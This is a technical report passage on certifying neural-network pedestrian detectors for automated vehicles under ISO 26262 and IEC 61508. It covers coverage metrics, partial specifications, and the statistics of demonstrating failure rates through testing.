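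Even a perfectly realistic simulator contains only the objects and behaviour that somebody put into it. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) recommends a gradual return from simulation to real vehicles, improving both along the way. SMIRK avoids the problem because its operational domain exists only in a simulator, so its results provide little evidence about real roads.

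### Fixing one hazard can affect another

In conventional software, engineers usually design safeguards against different hazards so that they do not interfere with each other and can be verified separately. ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains that this is not possible with training data. If developers add images to reduce one risk, they cannot be sure how the images will affect the network, and they cannot test that effect in isolation. The new images can also weaken what the network learned about other risks. The report calls this non-separability.

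The cause is that all the images influence the same weights. A training step on a new image *z* changes the weights by −η · ∇ℓ(z). To a first approximation, this changes the loss on another image *x* by

Δℓ(x) ≈ −η · ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(z)

where the dot between the two gradients means that the computer multiplies them weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, learning from *z* also improves the answer for *x*. If it is negative, the answer for *x* gets worse.

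If the SMIRK team added new images of wheelchair users to reduce the risk of missing a person, the network might learn that wheels and a metal frame indicate a person. SMIRK might then brake for an empty shopping trolley. The team would have reduced one of SMIRK's two hazards but increased the other, ghost braking.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues' measurements contain a possible example. They took a general-purpose detector and trained it further on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.25, a hidden left ankle raised the detector's miss rate by 32.7 points before the extra training and by 20.9 points after it. But the gap in miss rate between people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, and people seen from behind grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points. This gap widened at all four thresholds in the study, so the choice of threshold does not explain the increase. Because the extra training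 introduced a whole new collection of images, we cannot tell from this comparison which of them caused the change.

Interference is not always harmful. When *GA-EIRFS* increased the share of rare objects in training, the average score for frequent ones also rose slightly, from 0.712 to 0.716. But developers have to measure the effect each time, which adds to the testing. A team with ten independent safeguards needs ten checks, but if it adds data for ten hazards one after another and any addition could affect the rest, it needs to run all ten checks after each addition, or 100 in total.

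The team could save effort by adding all the data at once and running the ten checks only on the final network. The checks would show whether that network meets each requirement, but not which images were responsible for the results or whether the network still needs the images that developers added for a particular hazard.

### A catalogue of safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, have tried to organise these problems into a catalogue of "safety concerns". Some of them had published a list of nine in 2020, and the 2024 version has fourteen in four groups:

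| Source of the problem | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Limits on specifying the operational domain; incomplete coverage; distribution shift over time |
| The data | Overlap between training and test data; poor labels; bias; data from a different source than the data in use |
| The network | Side effects of training choices; unreliable confidence values; large reactions to small input changes; reasoning that people cannot follow |
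| The evaluation | Differences between intended, specified and actual behaviour; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

The catalogue describes causes and effects as ISO 21448 does. If the training data contain no examples of a particular stop sign, that safety concern leaves the network with a weakness, which has no effect until the car meets such a sign. The network may then misread the sign, and the car may fail to stop. The error does no harm if the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping.

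Abrecht and colleagues keep the problems separate from the remedies so that engineers can reuse the analysis in other projects. A remedy may also address several problems. Combining a camera with radar, for example, can help when the camera network overreacts to small changes and when its confidence is unreliable. The catalogue covers only perception networks that learn from labelled data and keep no memory of earlier images, so it would need additions to cover a system that learns to drive by trial and error.

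*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024) builds a method for writing safety cases on this idea and applies it to a driverless regional train. The method aims to show systematically that each concern is absent. That is realistic for some concerns, such as overlap between training and test images, which a team can search for and remove. It is much harder for incomplete coverage. Abrecht and colleagues expect some gap between the data and the open world to remain in every project, so a safety case would have to argue that the risk from this gap is small enough. The catalogue gives no method for quantifying that risk.

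## Which requirements of ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 does a trained network fail, and which still apply?

A trained network fails the requirements that depend on somebody reading the software, such as code review. It meets others, such as coding rules and structural coverage, so easily that meeting them means little. Requirements on architecture, timing, interfaces and testing mostly still apply.

A pedestrian detector meets some requirements and not others because it consists of inference code and weights. The inference code is ordinary software that multiplies and adds, and it can meet nearly every requirement. Most of the difficulties concern the weights, which determine what the detector recognises.

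| Requirement | Purpose | Result for the weights | Another way to meet the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Define correct behaviour | Only partly possible | A partial specification and a specification of the data |
| Traceability | Link each hazard to the software that addresses it, and back | Ends at the network as a whole | Links to data and tests |
| Architecture | Contain faults, guarantee timing | Mostly applies | Not needed |
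| Coding rules | Prevent common programming mistakes | Met trivially | Limits on the network's size |
| Code review | Find faults by reading | Fails | Review of the data, training code and network design |
| Structural coverage | Reveal untested parts of the program | Easy to reach, little information | Varied inputs, tests of sensitivity |
| Requirements-based tests | Compare behaviour with the specification | Apply as far as the specification goes | Target rates for each condition |
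| Tool qualification | Keep tools from introducing or hiding faults | Useful for conversion, limited for training | Tests of the finished network |

### Early counts of the affected methods

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard. Thirty-four of them concern single software units, and about 40% of those did not apply to machine learning. Of the techniques that the standard highly recommends, however, 70% apply directly or after adaptation, according to the summary of the same analysis in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020).

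Salay and Czarnecki followed in 2018 with a more detailed assessment, in which they blamed two obstacles: developers cannot write a complete specification, and people cannot interpret the weights. They calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing survives each obstacle. For ASIL *a*, the score is

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a), summed over the methods m

Here R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they cannot. Verification here means checking a design or program by review or analysis, and testing means running it. The averages over the four ASILs were:

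| Situation | Verification that remains | Testing that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector faces both obstacles at once, a case the table doesn't cover. If every method that still applies under each obstacle alone also applies under both together, between 49% and 52% of testing remains, and between 0% and 26% of verification. Testing therefore has to provide much more of the evidence than it does for ordinary software. The scores also count methods without measuring how many faults each one finds, and Radlak and colleagues make a similar criticism of the 2017 analysis.

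Borg and colleagues held six workshops on this question with the Swedish car industry, as part of a project that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker Volvo. They concluded that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to deep networks. The participants did not know what complete test coverage would mean for a network, or whether they could treat its mistakes like hardware failures and apply the standard's hardware targets. In a survey of 49 practitioners, mostly from the car and aerospace industries, 29 agreed that their organisations found machine learning particularly difficult to verify, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared.

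In *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) looked at the 27 unit-level methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D. They asked two safety experts how to adapt the seven methods that, according to Salay and colleagues' analysis, needed it.

These early assessments were all based on expert judgement and the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262. Later work confirmed their main division between code and weights, and experiments have strengthened the doubts about structural coverage. At least one of the assessments, on back-to-back testing, was too pessimistic.

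### Libraries comply, models mostly do not

The most systematic later assessment is Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full. It assesses each row of the tables of techniques in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. It separates the trained models from elements that are the same for every application, such as NVIDIA's CUDA C++ libraries for graphics chips.

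According to the annex, the techniques for programming languages and coding standards are applicable to libraries but "very difficult" to apply to models. Formal proof is possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI system. Interface tests, stress tests, response-time limits and worst-case execution time analysis all apply. So does fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

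Dozens of rows in the annex list a technique as applicable to AI "as well" without explaining how to apply it. The annex also covers only AI elements that can comply with existing standards, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 puts its example of a camera network for cars in a different class. The annex's "applicable" label therefore does not show that a pedestrian detector complies.

### Specifying what can be specified

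ISO 26262 expects the software requirements to describe each unit in enough detail for somebody to implement it. Developers cannot define "pedestrian" in that much detail, so Salay and Czarnecki would replace this requirement with two others. Developers would specify the training and test data, as SMIRK's developers did, and write the strongest partial specification they can. A partial specification is a set of constraints that every input and output must satisfy, including inputs that nobody has collected.

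One kind of constraint is a sufficient condition. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. A wheelchair user does not meet this condition but may still be a pedestrian. A necessary condition works the other way: an object eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian. Another kind of constraint is an invariant, a change *g* to the image that must not change the answer:

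f(g(x)) = f(x) for every image x

For example, moving everything in the image one pixel to the right should not make a pedestrian disappear.

Conditions about legs and torsos have a weakness that Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. A program that checks such a condition must first find a leg in the pixels, and "leg" is as hard to specify as "pedestrian". Invariants avoid this problem when they only require the answer to stay the same after a change such as a one-pixel shift, because a program can shift an image without identifying what is in it. But a detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies every invariant of this kind. Invariants can expose inconsistent answers, but developers still need labelled images to check whether consistent answers are right.

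Developers can sometimes replace a requirement that has no complete specification with one that does. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers use machine learning only if an ordinary program cannot do the job acceptably. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and a system that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives a similar example of a warehouse robot whose network estimates only the distance to each point in the camera image. An ordinary program then stops the robot if anything is too close. Engineers can measure the true distances and state a tolerance, so they can test the network against its requirement without defining a person.

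SMIRK cannot use this solution, because braking for every obstacle, even a plastic bag, would be ghost braking.

### Tracing in both directions

Traceability lets an assessor follow a hazard to the software that deals with it, or a piece of software back to the reason it exists. Annex A marks 13 of its 14 rows on traceability as applicable to AI. The exception is the step from the system's safety requirements to the software's, where the annex cites the difficulty of defining all possible pedestrians, including a person in a wheelchair.

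These verdicts are reasonable for documents because a team can still link each requirement to images and tests. Radlak and colleagues show that the existing ISO 26262 documents can hold this information. For instance, they put the data specification and labelling rules into the software safety requirements, and the frozen weights into the unit design.

Traceability suffers more in the backward direction, from implementation to requirements. In a conventional program, a reviewer can identify a function that serves no requirement as unintended and have it removed. A reviewer cannot do this with a network, because nobody can pick out the weights that make a pedestrian detector respond to a zebra crossing instead of the person on it.

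### Architecture

Architecture requirements call for dividing a system into parts, containing each part's faults and guaranteeing timing. They still largely apply to a trained network because they treat it as a box with defined inputs and outputs. Annex A accepts error-detecting codes, fixed allocation of memory and processor time, guaranteed cycle times, and independent monitors.

It rejects one architectural technique as "not appropriate" for AI: stateless design, in which the software's output depends only on its current input. This judgment is odd for a frozen image detector that processes one picture at a time, since such a detector is clearly stateless. It makes more sense for networks that retain information from earlier images or continue to learn.

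Salay and Czarnecki assume that developers use machine learning only for individual components in a conventional architecture. SMIRK fits this assumption because ordinary code handles the radar, the time to collision and the braking. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would have no internal interfaces for engineers to specify or test, so the architecture requirements would be much less useful.

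Radlak and colleagues want machine-learning engineers involved even earlier, when the team defines the system and its hazards. For example, a safety concept might call for two different networks on separate processors. The software team cannot carry out that plan if the hardware team has already chosen a computer with only one suitable processor.

### Coding rules and code review

The coding rules in ISO 26262 prevent common programming mistakes. The rules include strong typing, naming conventions, limited use of pointers, no recursion, and one entry and one exit for each function. The inference code should follow them, and a careful supplier can ensure that it does.

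A file of weights contains no pointers, functions or recursion, so it complies with the rules on them even if the network detects no children. Annex A suggests replacing limits on lines of code with limits on the number of nodes, connections or layers. Those limits may make a network easier to analyse, but even a small network has far too many weights for a person to read as logic.

Code review has a similar problem. A reviewer can see that the code for time to collision divides by the closing speed and ask what happens when that speed is zero, but cannot tell whether a network weight of 0.531 should have been 0.54.

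Reviewers could find faults even without a specification if they could follow the network's reasoning, so the loss is greater than it may appear. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians, so anyone could spot bad logic. They would therefore require developers to choose the most interpretable kind of model that can do the task, and to justify anything less interpretable in the safety case.

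Tools that explain the network's answers are a partial substitute, but each explanation covers only one image. Some highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network, which could show that it reacted to the crossing rather than the person. Salay and Czarnecki accept such an explanation as evidence only if it describes the network's actual computation. Other tools learn to produce the reasons a human might give, which can sound convincing but be unrelated to how the network reached its answer.

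The experts whom Henriksson and colleagues interviewed would inspect the training tools and the network's design instead of its weights. Such an inspection can find faults, such as a program that pairs images with the wrong labels or lets test images into the training set, but it doesn't show what the network learned from correct data.

### Structural coverage of a three-neuron network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. ISO 26262 lists three measures. Statement coverage is the share of statements that have run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that have occurred. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Low coverage is a warning because tests can't reveal faults in code they never run. Full coverage is useful evidence too, because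 programmers usually write separate branches for separate cases.

A very small network shows why this fails for learned software. Suppose its only input is a number *x*, the brightness of a pedestrian's clothing from 0 (black) to 10 (white). A pedestrian is always present, so the right answer is always "pedestrian". Each of the network's three neurons calculates a sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

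h₁ = max(0, x − 4)

h₂ = max(0, x − 5)

h₃ = max(0, x − 6)

output = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃

The system reports a pedestrian if the output is at least 0.5. For each neuron, the inference program repeats the same few lines of code, which multiply, add, and set the result to zero if it is negative.

| Clothing brightness x | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Detected |
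| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Detected |
| 4.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Detected |
| 5.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Detected |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Missed |

Two tests, one with a person in dark clothes (brightness 2) and one with a person in light clothes (brightness 8), run every line of the program. For every neuron, they also produce both outcomes of the program's only decision, which is whether a sum is negative. Both tests pass, and statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC are all 100%. But the network misses everyone whose clothing has a brightness between 4.5 and 5.5.

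The fault is in the numbers 4, 5 and 6 and in how the last line combines them. The program runs the same lines for grey clothes as for black ones, so code coverage cannot distinguish the two cases. According to Annex A, structural coverage applies to libraries and to the code that describes a model, but it is less informative there than for traditional code.

### Do neuron coverage measures find faults?

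Researchers have tried to repair structural coverage by measuring the activity of neurons instead of lines of code. The original measure comes from *DeepXplore* (2017), which defines neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. For a set of tests *T*,

NC(T) = (number of neurons n with hₙ(x) > t for some x in T) / (total number of neurons)

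In DeepXplore's experiments, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code of every network tested, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34%. For three networks that steer a car, neuron coverage was between 2.5% and 3.9%. So neuron coverage at least distinguishes a small test set from a large one, which code coverage did not.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. DeepXplore used 0.75, after rescaling the outputs of some layers to between 0 and 1. Many researchers instead count a neuron as covered if its output is positive. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% neuron coverage, and its own tests found further failures after coverage had reached 100%.

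The three-neuron network has the same problem. With a threshold of zero, the single test *x* = 8 activates all three neurons. A stricter measure could require tests for every combination of active and inactive neurons that can occur. The brightness values 2, 4.2, 5.8 and 8 cover all four combinations without revealing the fault. A network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to test.

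Later measures use more detailed information about neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares several, including one that divides each neuron's usual range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and another that counts values outside that range. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC by looking for pairs of tests in which a sign change in one neuron changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

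For a safety case, it matters whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults, and most of the evidence suggests that they do not. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven coverage measures in 210 combinations of network, data, measure and test-set size, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. One measure of how unusual the inputs are for the network correlated positively with faults in only 3 of 30 combinations.

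The version of MC/DC for networks did no better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Some of the images were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the network. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more of these images tended to have lower coverage. A team that chose its tests for high coverage could have ended up with fewer of the images that cause mistakes.

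Even DeepXplore's own results are ambiguous. It searches for inputs on which several networks disagree, and it can favour inputs that activate new neurons. Turning this preference on made the inputs more varied in all three comparisons, but the search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. DeepXplore attributes the drop to the search producing fewer near-copies of the same failure. This is plausible, but it supports neuron coverage as a measure of variety, not of how many faults remain.

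Two papers from 2026 still find weaknesses in coverage measures for neural networks. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise, so coverage rose mainly in response to novelty. Coverage was a much better guide to variety, reflecting the number of categories in a test set in 30 of 33 configurations. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) examines a leading newer measure, based on how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together, and concludes that it does not qualify as a coverage criterion. The measure has no upper limit, so coverage can never be complete.

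Most of these experiments used small image classifiers or language models, and many counted adversarial inputs as faults, although a car is more likely to make other kinds of mistakes. A detector trained for real roads could behave differently. But a safety case needs evidence that high coverage makes undetected faults less likely, and these studies do not provide it. Low coverage can still be a sign that a team's test images are too similar.

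The experts interviewed by Henriksson and colleagues had dismissed the measure in 2018. They said current tools could already meet the branch coverage and MC/DC requirements, but that full branch coverage of a network is irrelevant. They cared more about how strongly the network's output reacts to small disturbances, which testers can measure by adding noise, blur or small shifts to images whose correct answer they know.

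### Tests against requirements

ISO 26262 lists five methods for testing a software unit. Interface tests and resource tests work the same way for a network as for other software. Fault injection also works. For example, testers can randomly change some of the trained weights and check whether the rest of the system tolerates the change.

Requirements-based tests work for the behavior that the partial specification covers, but setting the pass criterion is a problem. Salay and Czarnecki interpret the standard to mean that every failure on the test set is serious, at every ASIL. Engineers tolerate a very low rate of random hardware failures because they cannot eliminate them, whereas programmers can correct every software error they know about. SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement allows mistakes on images the developers have already seen. If the developers retrained the network until it got every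 test image right, they would need new images for an independent test.

Conventional testers also save effort by dividing inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and testing a few values from each. SMIRK's code treats all objects less than four seconds away the same way, so a tester can concentrate on values just below and just above four seconds. Annex A lists the technique as applicable to AI, but Henriksson and colleagues found it unclear how to apply it to deep learning. People may group "pedestrians in grey clothes" into one class, but a network may not treat them all alike. The three-neuron network detects a person at brightness 4.2 and misses one at 5, even though the same neurons are active for both. Testers can keep the classes but must draw many images from each and estimate a miss rate.

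A passed test can also mislead if the network got the right answer for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki propose a requirement to check why each test passed or failed. This again depends on interpreting the network, so teams can only partly meet the requirement.

The remaining method, back-to-back testing, was originally meant to compare a design model with the code that programmers or tools produce from it. Salay and Czarnecki judged that it did not apply to machine learning, but Radlak and colleagues found it useful for comparing the network in the training software with the version converted for the car, by running both on the same images. The test is worth doing because Rane found that conversion can change individual outputs even when accuracy stays nearly the same.

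### Qualifying the tools

A faulty compiler can turn correct source code into an incorrect program, so functional safety standards also require confidence in development tools. The contents list of the 2025 draft third edition of IEC 61508-3, as published by the Slovenian Institute for Standardization, includes a binding annex on tools that developers use outside the running system. Its rules cover planning, documentation and classifying each tool by how a team uses it.

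ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes between training a network and running it. Training is difficult to certify because developers typically use general-purpose software such as TensorFlow, which wasn't written for safety work. TR 5469 describes the conversion tool TensorRT as certified. Testers found a defect in one version of TensorRT, so developers should compare the network before and after conversion even if the tool is certified.

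Qualifying a training tool would also achieve less than qualifying a compiler. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, so a safe source should yield a safe program. Training software has no such source to preserve, so it could calculate every gradient correctly and still produce a network that fails to detect wheelchair users because the training images or the loss function were inadequate.

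The evidence therefore has to come mainly from testing the finished network, which makes the testing tools more important. A fault in the program that scores the results could hide cases where the network missed a pedestrian, and later steps might not reveal them. Unlike the network, this program has a clear specification, so developers can build and qualify it by conventional methods.

### The entry on "artificial intelligence – fault correction"

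The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in one row of its table of software architecture techniques. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. This row is the source of IEC 61508's reputation for forbidding AI. Radlak and colleagues, for instance, write that the standard "explicitly recommends not using artificial intelligence algorithms".

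According to its description in Part 7 of the standard, the entry covers only AI that forecasts faults, corrects them, or supports maintenance and supervision while the equipment is running. The description also mentions rules derived from the specification, which fits older rule-based expert systems better than a network trained on images. The entry might cover a network that reconstructs the readings of a failed sensor, but it doesn't cover one that detects pedestrians, because that network does not correct faults in the braking system.

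A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended", but has to explain the reasons during safety planning and agree on them with the assessor. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that the entry is under review for future editions. The comparable list of error-handling methods in ISO 26262, as reproduced by Salay and Czarnecki, has four entries, none of which mentions AI.

Read correctly, the entry is not a ban, but this gives developers little practical help. The developers of a pedestrian detector at SIL 2 or above still have to satisfy the other rows on specification, review, analysis and testing, or justify an alternative for each one they cannot apply.

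## Can a network be given a failure rate, and how much testing would prove it?

A frozen network can have a failure rate, but only for a particular mix of situations. Testing alone can rarely show that the rate meets the targets for safety hardware. One car would have to drive for about 3,400 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### Systematic errors that arrive at random

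A pedestrian detector's mistakes look systematic under the definitions in IEC 61508, because a detector with fixed weights repeats them on the same image and only changing the network removes them. On this view, the standards are right to require good methods for software rather than set a failure rate.

In *VEDLIoT*, a description of a European project on energy-efficient deep learning, Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) write, by contrast, that software faults can no longer be assumed to be purely systematic, because deep learning is probabilistic. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a network will perform as intended and that its behaviour depends on the data. Those are good reasons to distrust a network, but they do not make its errors random.

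NASA researchers had largely resolved this dispute decades earlier, for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program is either right or wrong for each input. The outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order, however, so the errors occur at unpredictable times. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, express the same idea as a formula for automated vehicles. In simplified form, the probability of failure in a randomly chosen situation is

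θ = Σ Op(x) · I(x), summed over all situations x

Here I(x) is 1 if the system fails in situation x and 0 if it does not. Op(x) is the operational profile, the share of situations in actual use that are of type x. For a frozen network, the weights fix I(x), so the only randomness is in which situations occur, which Op(x) describes.

The three-neuron network misses everyone in mid-grey clothing, so it misses 2% of pedestrians if 2% of them wear it. If grey coats come into fashion and that share rises to 20%, the network misses 20%, even though its weights are unchanged. A failure rate therefore describes a network in a particular environment, and it can be wrong for the same network elsewhere.

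Conventional software has a failure rate in the same sense. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) find it odd that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a whole safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. They think such demonstrations should be routine but know of very few. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a team that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

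### Spending part of the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to fit network errors into the existing standards. Braband works for the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the assessment company TÜV Rheinland. In their reading, a standard such as IEC 61508 requires a predictable system, in which good methods make systematic failures negligible and random failures are rare enough. A trained network is a statistical model fitted to a sample, so some of its decisions will be wrong. If engineers can calculate how often, the network is predictable in a statistical sense, and its errors can count toward the limit on random failures.

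Their example is a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. The measurements in each group follow a bell curve, and the program calls everything above a threshold *z* "right". If the "left" group has mean *m* and standard deviation σ, the probability of misplacing a "left" object is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The program has to estimate *m* and σ from a sample, so Braband and Schäbe add 2γ to cover the chance that the estimates are further off than their confidence limits allow. A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand may fail in at most one demand in ten. They give 0.05 of this 0.1 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI, and divide the AI's share into α = 0.025 and 2γ = 0.025.

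With α = 0.025, the threshold is 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the "left" group. The limit at SIL 4 is 0.0001, and dividing it in the same way would put the threshold 4.06 standard deviations above the mean. The result would then depend on the bell curve being accurate in a range where there are almost no measurements to check it.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because they assume they know the true distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of pedestrian images. They pose a slightly harder problem, classifying points on a plane drawn from an unknown distribution, as an open research challenge. Their proposal includes network errors in the safety calculation but gives no method for quantifying them.

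Even when a network has the right failure rate, its errors are distributed differently from hardware failures. Suppose a million cars each drive 300 hours a year and have 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which makes 30 failures a year. If worn-out components cause them, they will probably occur in unrelated places and circumstances. But if the network causes them, all 30 might involve people lying on the road. Or they might all be ghost braking at one bridge whose shadow resembles a person, in which case a driver who crosses it every morning would face a rate far higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour.

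Every car also has the same weights, so a new kind of scooter could raise the failure rate across the whole fleet within a few months. A second computer running the same network protects against a broken chip but not against an error in the weights. The budget method can therefore give a reasonable estimate of the total number of failures, but a safety case also needs a rate for each important situation.

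### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a system at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

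The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6. The same formula applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Ladkin and Littlewood list the required hours for the upper limit of each SIL band, and the last two columns show those hours as calendar time.

| Limit per hour | Level | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One car driving day and night | 100 cars driving day and night |
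|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

A manufacturer could manage the first row and perhaps the second.

These are minimum figures. After one failure, the testers need 4.7/p hours in total instead of 3/p. A system that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure probability is about half the permitted one. At a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, such a system has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the testers would have to allow up to 12 failures and test for about 190 million hours.

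The same limit applies to ordinary software. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini published a similar analysis in 1993. Ladkin and Littlewood call both papers canonical and conclude that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough to establish confidence in critical software. Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Zhao and colleagues summarise that paper as showing that the required mileage is very large and that other methods are needed. For a limit of one death in 100 million miles, for example, 3/p gives 300 million miles without a death.

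Customers' cars accumulate hours much faster than test cars. A million cars driving 300 hours a year would reach 30 million hours in about five weeks, but the network would be controlling their brakes during those hours. The manufacturer could first run the network without giving it access to the brakes. Someone would then have to find its errors among more than three trillion frames, the number recorded in 30 million hours at 30 frames per second.

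Functions that act only on demand need much less testing. Under IEC 61508, a function needed less than about once a year has its failure limit set per demand rather than per hour. At SIL 3 the limit is 10⁻³, and showing that a function meets it takes 3,000 demands without a failure. Emergency braking for a pedestrian might qualify, because most drivers rarely need it. Ghost braking would still need an hourly limit, because the detector can raise a false alarm at any point in a journey.

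### Why one wrong frame is not a failure

A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If every wrong frame were a dangerous failure, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow an error probability of

10⁻⁷ / 108,000 ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³ per frame

No image network comes close to this. SMIRK's requirements allow false alarms in 0.1% of images, which is up to 36 an hour at ten images per second.

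Fortunately, most wrong frames are harmless. Many contain no pedestrian to miss, or only people on the pavement who are in no danger. A braking system can also wait for several frames to agree. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* formalises this for a system that has to detect a sign. If the system needs at least *x* detections in *n* frames, it fails only when it misses the sign in n − x + 1 frames or more. For misses that occur independently with probability *q*, the probability of failure is

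P(failure) = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n − x + 1 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of *n*.

If a network misses a pedestrian in 7% of frames and its errors are independent between frames, a rule that requires three detections in five frames reduces the probability of a miss to 0.3%. Under the same assumption, false alarms in 0.1% of frames become false confirmations with a probability of only about 10⁻⁸. But successive frames look much alike, so errors tend to occur together. If the network always gets all five frames right or all five wrong, the probabilities remain at 7% and 0.1%. A real system will be somewhere in between, depending on how its errors cluster.

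It is more useful to count encounters. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind a BMW system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They calculate the rate of injuries from a situation as

λ = λₛ · p_b · p_c · p_i

The rate of a given injury is the product of four factors: how often the situation arises, the probability that the system reacts wrongly, the probability that this leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision causes the injury. In one example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane about once in 50 hours. A car that does not react will hit it, and one such collision in ten is fatal. If this situation may cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail in at most one encounter in two million.

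By the 3/p rule, proving a failure rate of one in two million encounters takes six million encounters, or 300 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. Although this rate sounds far easier to prove than 9 × 10⁻¹³ per frame, counting encounters reduces the work only if the team can stage or simulate them and skip the uneventful hours between them.

### What the calculation assumes

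The 3/p rule assumes that trials are independent. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much this matters for road recordings. They tested laser-scanner detectors that accept a detection only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. For a limit of 1% wrong detections among those accepted, they needed at least 299 independent samples to choose the threshold and 368 to test it.

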